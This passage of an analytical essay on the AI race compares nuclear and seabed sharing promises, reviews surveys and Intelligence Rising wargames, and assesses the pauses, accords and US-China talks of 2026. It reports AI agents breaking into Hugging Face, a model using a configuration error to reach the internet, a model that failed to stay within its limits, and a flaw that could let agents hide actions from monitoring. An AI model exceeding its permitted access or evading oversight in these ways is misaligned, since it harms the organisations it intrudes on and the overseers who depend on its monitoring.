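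Meanwhile, the US arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal grew from about 120 to roughly 1,600 over the same period. The US total peaked at about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet total reached around 40,000 in the 1980s. Eisenhower's offer set no limit on producing new nuclear material, so a country could contribute to the agency and still add to its stockpile.

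The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the promise of shared benefits part of a larger bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI committed all members, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming, but set no deadline.

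In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the main exporters responded by restricting sales to everyone, especially of technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Many developing countries saw this as a breach of Article IV. The exporters could reply that the same article makes the right to nuclear energy depend on not seeking weapons. The article doesn't specify which technologies a supplier must share, so both sides could claim to be following it.

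Political scientists still disagree about whether help with civilian nuclear projects spread weapons programmes. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that civilian projects train people and supply equipment that make a bomb cheaper to build later. A government might accept help with no thought of weapons and become interested in them later, when a neighbour becomes a threat.

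In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller disputes the conventional view that nuclear energy programmes make the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. He accepts that nuclear energy gives a country more technical ability to build a bomb, but finds that political effects counteract this. A civilian programme attracts attention, so other countries are more likely to discover secret work on weapons. It also leaves the government with more to lose from sanctions, because power stations often depend on foreign fuel and parts.

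Fuhrmann and Miller may disagree partly because Fuhrmann counts cooperation agreements, which can cover research reactors and training, while Miller studies nuclear energy programmes. A country can learn a lot from a research reactor without becoming dependent on anyone, whereas a network of power stations creates years of dependence. Some governments also sought help because they already wanted a bomb, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the help itself.

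In AI, access to a system that runs on the giver's servers resembles a power station with imported fuel, while a gift of chips and training is closer to a research reactor. If Fuhrmann and Miller are both partly right, the help that is safest to give also leaves the recipient most exposed to a broken promise.

The treaty has done better than many people expected in the 1960s. Nearly every country belongs to it, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has joined, announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. The number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. But most of that fall came after the end of the Cold War, and many countries gave up the idea of a bomb because they had American protection or feared sanctions. The offer of shared energy made the bargain easier to accept, but nobody can say how much it contributed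 to their restraint.

### The common heritage on the seabed

The dispute over the deep seabed was more directly about wealth, because it didn't involve an arsenal. On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, gave a speech about the metals on the ocean floor. Relying on estimates by the mining engineer John Mero, he said that nodules in the Pacific held enough copper for 6,000 years at the rate the world was using it, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. Pardo proposed an international agency to manage the seabed beyond national limits. He predicted that by 1975 it could take in about $6 billion a year, with at least $5 billion left for poor countries.

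In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the international seabed the "common heritage of mankind", with no votes against. Countries found it much harder to agree on who would run the mining. Developing countries wanted an international company, the Enterprise, to mine on everyone's behalf, while industrial countries wanted an authority that would license their own companies.

In the 1970s, negotiators settled on a system that combined the two. A company would survey an area large enough for two mines, and the authority would choose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Since the company wouldn't know which half it would keep, it had a reason to divide the area into halves of equal value. The Enterprise would still need money and equipment to mine its half.

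The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea therefore required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms and member states to help finance it. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and allowed a later conference to change the system without every member's consent. President Ronald Reagan's administration rejected these terms. The United States already had a 1980 law for licensing its own companies, and it voted against the convention with three other countries. Most other industrial countries also declined to ratify it.

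Industrialized countries had strong bargaining power because they had most of the capital and technology. By the early 1990s, metal prices had disappointed investors and nobody was mining the seabed, so developing countries were defending rules for an industry that didn't exist. The convention was about to take effect without most of the countries that could pay for it. A 1994 agreement removed the duty to sell technology and the production limits. Members no longer had to finance the Enterprise, which would have to begin through joint ventures. The agreement also reserved a council seat for the largest economy, the United States.

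Most industrial countries then joined. The US Senate never approved membership, so the United States obtained most of the changes it wanted without accepting the treaty. The International Seabed Authority, which the convention created, has since issued about 30 exploration contracts. Its members have spent years working on rules for commercial mining, including how much companies should pay and how to share the money.

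In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 law, including for areas outside any country's jurisdiction. Within days, a US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. China and the head of the Seabed Authority objected that no country could authorise this alone. The Authority's members met that July but did not finish their rules. About 40 governments wanted a ban or a pause because mining might damage ocean life. In January 2026, the US government let applicants seek an exploration licence and a commercial permit together. Poor countries had still received none of the billions that Pardo predicted in his speech more than half a century earlier.

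### What made these promises hold or fail

The parts of these promises that lasted longest also served the stronger side. American companies profited from exporting reactors, and both superpowers wanted inspectors to stop other countries from building bombs. OpenAI's new shares help the nonprofit and leave the company free to raise money. The stronger side delayed or avoided promises that would have required it to give up a future advantage. The nuclear powers were slow to disarm, the industrial countries escaped the duty to sell mining technology, and OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns.

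The outcomes also depended on who could object effectively. The attorneys general could hold up OpenAI's restructuring, and the industrial countries could leave the Seabed Authority without funding or mining companies. Developing countries had the votes to write their share of seabed wealth into a treaty, but they lacked the ships and capital to mine the minerals themselves. When the richer countries refused to take part, developing countries had little choice but to renegotiate.

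Delay also weakened the promise to share seabed profits. Negotiators spent decades dividing profits that never came, so nobody found out whether the rich countries would have paid. Civilian nuclear aid began within a few years, and the countries that received it had a reactor or trained staff even if later promises failed. A promise about AI would be more believable if its benefits also began while the leader still needed something from the other side.

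These cases can't show which factor was decisive. They are famous partly because they were controversial, and quieter promises may have gone better. Seabed mining never gave anyone the power to dominate a rival, while nuclear weapons gave both superpowers the means to destroy each other. AI could resemble either one, or develop much faster than both.

A party deciding whether to rely on a promised share can ask what it could do if the other side broke the promise. A shareholder might sue, and a country with a research programme in reserve might resume developing AI. A party that could only complain should give the promise very little weight when deciding whether to stop racing.

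## Checking whether a vision has changed anyone's conduct

It took decades to learn whether the rich countries would keep their promises about the seabed. Anyone who hopes that a shared vision of abundance will slow the AI race needs to know sooner whether it is working. The best check is to look for steps that a party would not take unless its aims or expectations had changed. An observer compares what a party did before and after it adopted the vision, then asks what else could explain the difference.

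Endorsing a vision doesn't show that it has changed someone's conduct. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. He may have believed the letter, but signing it was a poor predictor of what he would do next.

### How much an act should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer sees a 20 per cent chance that a vision has changed a government's aims. Each piece of evidence then changes the odds by a simple rule:

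new odds = old odds × (chance of the act if the aims changed ÷ chance of the act if they didn't).

The chances in this table are invented for illustration.

| What the government does | Chance if its aims changed | Chance if they didn't | Observer's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the vision | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Pauses for two weeks after an accident | 90% | 75% | 23% |
| Admits a rival's inspectors to its largest data centres | 30% | 3% | 71% |
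| Doesn't admit them | 70% | 97% | 15% |

A government's endorsement of a shared vision is very weak evidence that its aims have changed, because almost any government would give one. Admitting inspectors is much stronger evidence, since very few governments would do it without a change of aims. A single refusal to admit them is only weak evidence against a change, because Drexler's strategy allows even a sincere government to wait. But if a government turned down five separate chances to admit inspectors, and each refusal counted as fresh evidence, the estimated probability that its aims had changed would fall below 5 per cent.

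An observer also has to consider why a party would take a costly step if the vision had no effect on it.

| Costly act | Another possible reason for it | What would point to a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | The product isn't ready, or a failure would bring lawsuits | The company waits even after a rival releases something similar |
| Pausing training | An accident forced repairs | The pause continues after the repairs |
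| Admitting inspectors | Customers, insurers or courts demanded them | A rival helps choose the inspectors, and they can publish what they find |
| Giving up a lead | The party was about to lose it anyway | It acts while it is still clearly ahead |
| Redirecting spending | Investors lost patience | Safety gets a larger share of a budget that isn't shrinking |

It helps to define restraint before looking at the record, because almost any conduct can pass for restraint in hindsight, and to compare a party that adopted the vision with a similar one that didn't. If a company that adopted it increases its spending by 30 per cent and one that didn't increases it by 35 per cent, the vision probably explains no more than 5 percentage points of restraint. Even this comparison can mislead, because rivals react to each other. The company that didn't adopt the vision might slow down because its competitor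 did, making the vision's effect look smaller, or speed up to take advantage, making the effect look larger.

### A message about common humanity

The closest thing to a direct test of a hopeful message on the AI race is an experiment on rivalry with China. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) included it in *Artificial intelligence*, their survey of 2,000 American adults. All participants in the experiment read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning. One group read nothing else, while each of the other three also read a short news article.

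- The nationalist article said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The war-risk article said the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

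Everyone then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the war-risk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, according to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment. The report's *Executive summary* calls the reduction slight, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The war-risk article had no clear effect on support for cooperation, and the nationalist and common-humanity articles had no clear effect on support for either policy.

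On average, people weakly agreed with both policies, and their answer to one barely predicted their answer to the other. Those who read the war-risk article were more likely to see the two as alternatives. This suggests that if a vision promises both abundance and security without saying what each side must give up, readers may support cooperation and a larger arsenal at the same time.

The experiment is weaker evidence against hopeful messages than it first appears. The common-humanity article also warned of war, so it mixed hope with fear, and it wasn't about a thousandfold increase in wealth. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 500 people. That is enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation fairly reliably, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. Participants also read only one article, and agreeing in a survey to give up an American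 advantage had no real consequences for them.

Public views of which country leads in AI have also changed. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 52 per cent rated China's AI research above average or best in the world, and 46 per cent said the same of American research. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many Americans said China was more advanced as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead.

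More recent research has measured existing attitudes instead of trying to change them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares support for different kinds of AI regulation in several countries. People who considered AI riskier, or its effects on society harder to predict, had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. This fits the idea that fear makes people more cautious, but something else about these people might explain both their fear and their preference.

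The same research gives little reason to expect the public in China or the United States, the two countries that matter most, to press for a joint agreement. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is more hopeful. It argues that people increasingly recognise the cost of uncontrolled AI, which leaves more room for cooperation. It notes that about 60 per cent of the public supported the pause that Musk and others called for in 2023, but accepts that concern doesn't necessarily change policy. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as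 Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests a vision of abundance by itself, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could give one group a description of a thousandfold expansion, a second group the same description with a guaranteed share for each country, a third group a warning about AI accidents, and a fourth group nothing. They could then ask participants for a small but real sacrifice, such as donating part of their payment to a group that promotes arms control. If the second group gave more than the first, that would support the view that people need to know who gets what.

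### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Role-play more closely resembles the decisions of governments and companies, because players must act while their rivals are also acting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from running a game called Intelligence Rising 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024.

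In the basic game, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team decides how to divide its AI research and takes up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything. Teams choose without seeing each other's choices, and can keep their own secret afterwards. The facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own victory conditions, but some outcomes make everybody lose.

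Players shared an interest in avoiding disaster from the start, but they still found it hard to cooperate. They usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, for example by taking over a company. Deception was common even when teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Company teams stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own plans. The teams tended to split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI.

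Good outcomes almost always required coordination. The facilitators came to believe that good outcomes often also required an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Over time, the facilitators grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race if such an agreement protected Western countries. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a guarantee like this would lower enmity because it makes losing less terrible. A promise of riches would lower enmity only if the loser also expected to keep its independence.

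Like the evidence on Mont Fleur, most of this evidence comes from people who ran the exercise, which weakens it. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at effective altruism conferences. Their failures to cooperate are discouraging because one might expect such players to be unusually careful, but they may also have been acting out the race they had already read about.

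The facilitators didn't set out to test the effect of a shared vision. Researchers could test it by randomly choosing half of the games and having the teams in those games agree on a picture of abundance before the first turn. In every game, the facilitators would record how much research each team devoted to safety, whether it accepted inspections and how often it acted in secret. If agreements survived in 30 per cent of ordinary games and 60 per cent of games with a vision, the researchers would need about 84 games to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even a difference that large. That is nearly twice as many games as the facilitators ran in four years.

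### Promises of plenty and record investment

The heads of leading AI companies have described abundance for years. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed taxing large companies and private land to pay every American adult a share of the wealth from AI. He estimated that the payment could reach about $13,500 a year within a decade. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

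Musk told a technology conference in Paris in 2024 that, if things go well, AI and robots will provide all the goods and services people want. He expects a "universal high income" and thinks work will become optional. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in 2025 that AI could bring a change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. He has spoken of "radical abundance" if all goes well, but sees distributing the gains fairly as more of a political question.

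Some of these statements are specific about the wealth, but none of them commits a company to slow down or accept a rival's victory. Musk promises a high income without saying who would pay for it, and Altman's fund would need a law that Congress has not passed.

Meanwhile, investment has grown quickly. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77 per cent. The Financial Times compiled these figures after the companies' first-quarter results, and Tom's Hardware reported them in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

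That comparison needs some care because only one of the three men, Hassabis, works for one of the four companies, although Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. More importantly, a company would build data centres whether it sincerely wanted abundance or wanted to beat its rivals. The spending shows that the companies expect AI to be enormously valuable, but not that agreeing about a good future has made any of them less eager to build advanced AI first. Better tests would be the share of computing that each company devotes to safety and any large project that it shares with a competitor.

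### How companies promoted the race with China

Some of the companies that promised plenty for everyone also told the US government that the United States had to beat China. The two messages are compatible if a company believes that only an American victory will lead to abundance. But they affect a rival differently, and the second directly undermines a shared vision.

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration introduced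 broad export controls on chips and the equipment to make them in October 2022.

Companies that sold AI to the military made similar arguments. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either America or its adversaries would own AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Over this period, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

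Two 2026 articles, one in Fortune and one in Beijing Review, criticise talk of an AI race. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) calls the race argument a "self-serving con". He points out that the administration warning about China also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to the country, and that Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. He thinks many Chinese developers would probably slow down if American companies did, because they learn from the outputs of stronger American models. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná quotes OpenAI's statement that the race is one the United States "can and must win". Paraná argues that such talk can bring about the race it describes, since each side concludes that any restraint will only help the other.

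All these writers have relevant connections. Transformer's main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, as the article discloses. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for limits on AI, and Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine. Their quotations and contract figures are easy to check, though. Critics of the companies talk about a race, and so does the US government. Its AI Action Plan opens with the claim that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance", as quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*.

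It is harder to show that the companies created the race. China did announce that it wanted to lead, and officials had their own reasons to worry about its army. Companies that won contracts after a speech might have won them anyway. Some executives are probably sincere, even if they also have a financial interest. The evidence does show that companies used the rivalry to seek contracts, public investment and lighter regulation, so a vision meant to calm the race would threaten some people's business plans.

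### Why the pauses of 2026 happened

There was more visible restraint in 2026 than in any earlier year. Four motives could explain it, and each should produce a different pattern. Hope of abundance should lead to restraint as the vision spreads, along with some arrangement for sharing. Fear of harm should lead to restraint after accidents or warnings. Commercial interest should favour steps that reassure customers or head off regulation, and rivalry should favour steps that hurt the other side more. But an act can follow a warning, a speech or a summit without resulting from it, and several motives usually operate at once.

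In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its permitted limits in internal tests.

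During its September pause in frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

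Fear of harm best explains these pauses. They followed accidents, and the September pause ended once OpenAI thought it had made the necessary repairs. Commercial interest probably contributed, because a company whose agents break into other organisations can expect to be sued and to lose customers. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Hope of abundance doesn't explain the timing well, since Altman had been promising it for at least five years. His hopes may have made him more willing to stop when something went wrong, but there is no evidence of this in the record.

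The pauses were also short. In the model of three racing companies described earlier, keeping to a common pace would add 51 months to the dangerous stretch of development, and 11 days is less than 1 per cent of that. Shelving a finished AI system is a bigger sacrifice, although one that does not stay within its limits may have had little value as a product.

Letting in outside evaluators was arguably the more significant step. METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and published their findings in October. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By exposing itself to this kind of criticism, OpenAI did more than endorse safety. However, the evaluators were American,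 like the company, and their review did nothing to reassure China.

### Amodei's call and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay calling on companies to slow down, which Global Times attacked as a plan to preserve the American lead. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

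Musk's post is an endorsement, so it doesn't count by the standard above. Altman's pledge will count once the evaluators are working with real access. Anthropic deserves some credit for going first, but its pledge needs the same check.

Two years before his appeal, Amodei had described a future of abundance in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which called for democracies to scale up AI quickly. The main change since then was that AI had become more dangerous, as AI agents had spent the summer breaking into real organisations. That makes fear of harm the most likely reason for the appeal. Rivalry shaped its terms, since he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. A slower pace can also help a company's business if customers trust it to be careful or if it is already ahead. Outsiders can't easily separate these motives, but they could start by seeing whether Anthropic still favoured coordination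 if it fell behind.

Six of the companies took a more formal step on 29 September by signing the White House Accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

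Commercial interest explains much of this. A voluntary accord burdens a company less than a law, and signing one may help to prevent a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force, which gave companies a reason to show that this was unnecessary. Zuckerberg emphasised the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Fear of harm also played a part, if only because the summer's accidents had reduced public confidence.

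Critics soon asked how independent the audits would be. In a Fortune article headed "Who audits the AI auditors?", Schellman CEO Desai (2026) wrote that the accord had a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules about auditors. It is still a good question, because a company that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

The accord had no published timetable that an observer could check until administration officials met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to a set of dates.

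| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models entering digital systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

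These commitments are useful because anyone can check whether the companies have met the deadlines. But they may require only small changes in conduct. OpenAI had already let two outside groups review its systems, so hiring an auditor is a smaller change for it than for a company that had never had an outside review. And since the accord lets each company choose its own speed, a company could meet all four deadlines while training larger models faster than ever. Meeting them would show that it had become more careful about accidents, but not that it had become less determined to win.

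### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to start a new series of talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) noted that talks on trade and military matters were continuing alongside it.

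The governments appear to have kept to that timetable. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report dated 11 November from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue has begun. Mint lists the dialogue's subjects as AI safety, risk management, testing models and keeping humans in charge of critical decisions. Bessent said cooperation was necessary to prevent technological risks and misunderstandings, but that fundamental differences remained and the two countries would go on competing.

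Those subjects all concern preventing harm, and none involves dividing the wealth that AI might create, so a shared fear explains the dialogue better than a shared hope. The dialogue is still somewhat useful to Drexler's strategy, which needs officials who know each other and have discussed awkward possibilities before a crisis. But a dialogue requires little sacrifice unless one side reveals something it would rather have kept secret.

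Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action by itself.

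In November 2024, Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen agreement extends that principle to major military action in general, which is a real advance in the stated commitment. Neither his account nor Xi's describes a way for either country to verify that the other is complying. A country could also accept the principle without changing much if its generals already wanted to keep these decisions for themselves.

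Actions around the meeting were less cooperative than the words. Three days earlier, Global Times reports, the US Commerce Department had limited remote use of some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected. After the meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The chip restrictions cost American companies sales, so by the standard used here they are better evidence of American aims than the friendly words. They suggest that rivalry still guides chip policy, even as fear of accidents leads the two governments to talk.

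Leaders who want farm sales or prestige have reason to sound cooperative about AI whether or not they share a vision of its future. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes Trump and Xi holding hands and briefly hugging, and Trump asking China to buy more from American farmers after his party's losses in the midterm elections. A consultant at the summit told the newspaper that progress on farm trade was easier than on AI or chips. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), analysts say Trump has gained little from the three meetings, while Xi has strengthened his position in the world.

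Better evidence will soon be available. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Both governments would give something up if they agreed to let each other's experts test their most advanced models, and so would the United States if it offered to relax chip controls in return for inspections. Among the companies, the clearest sign would be one that delays a profitable release because of an auditor's finding while a competitor goes ahead with its own.
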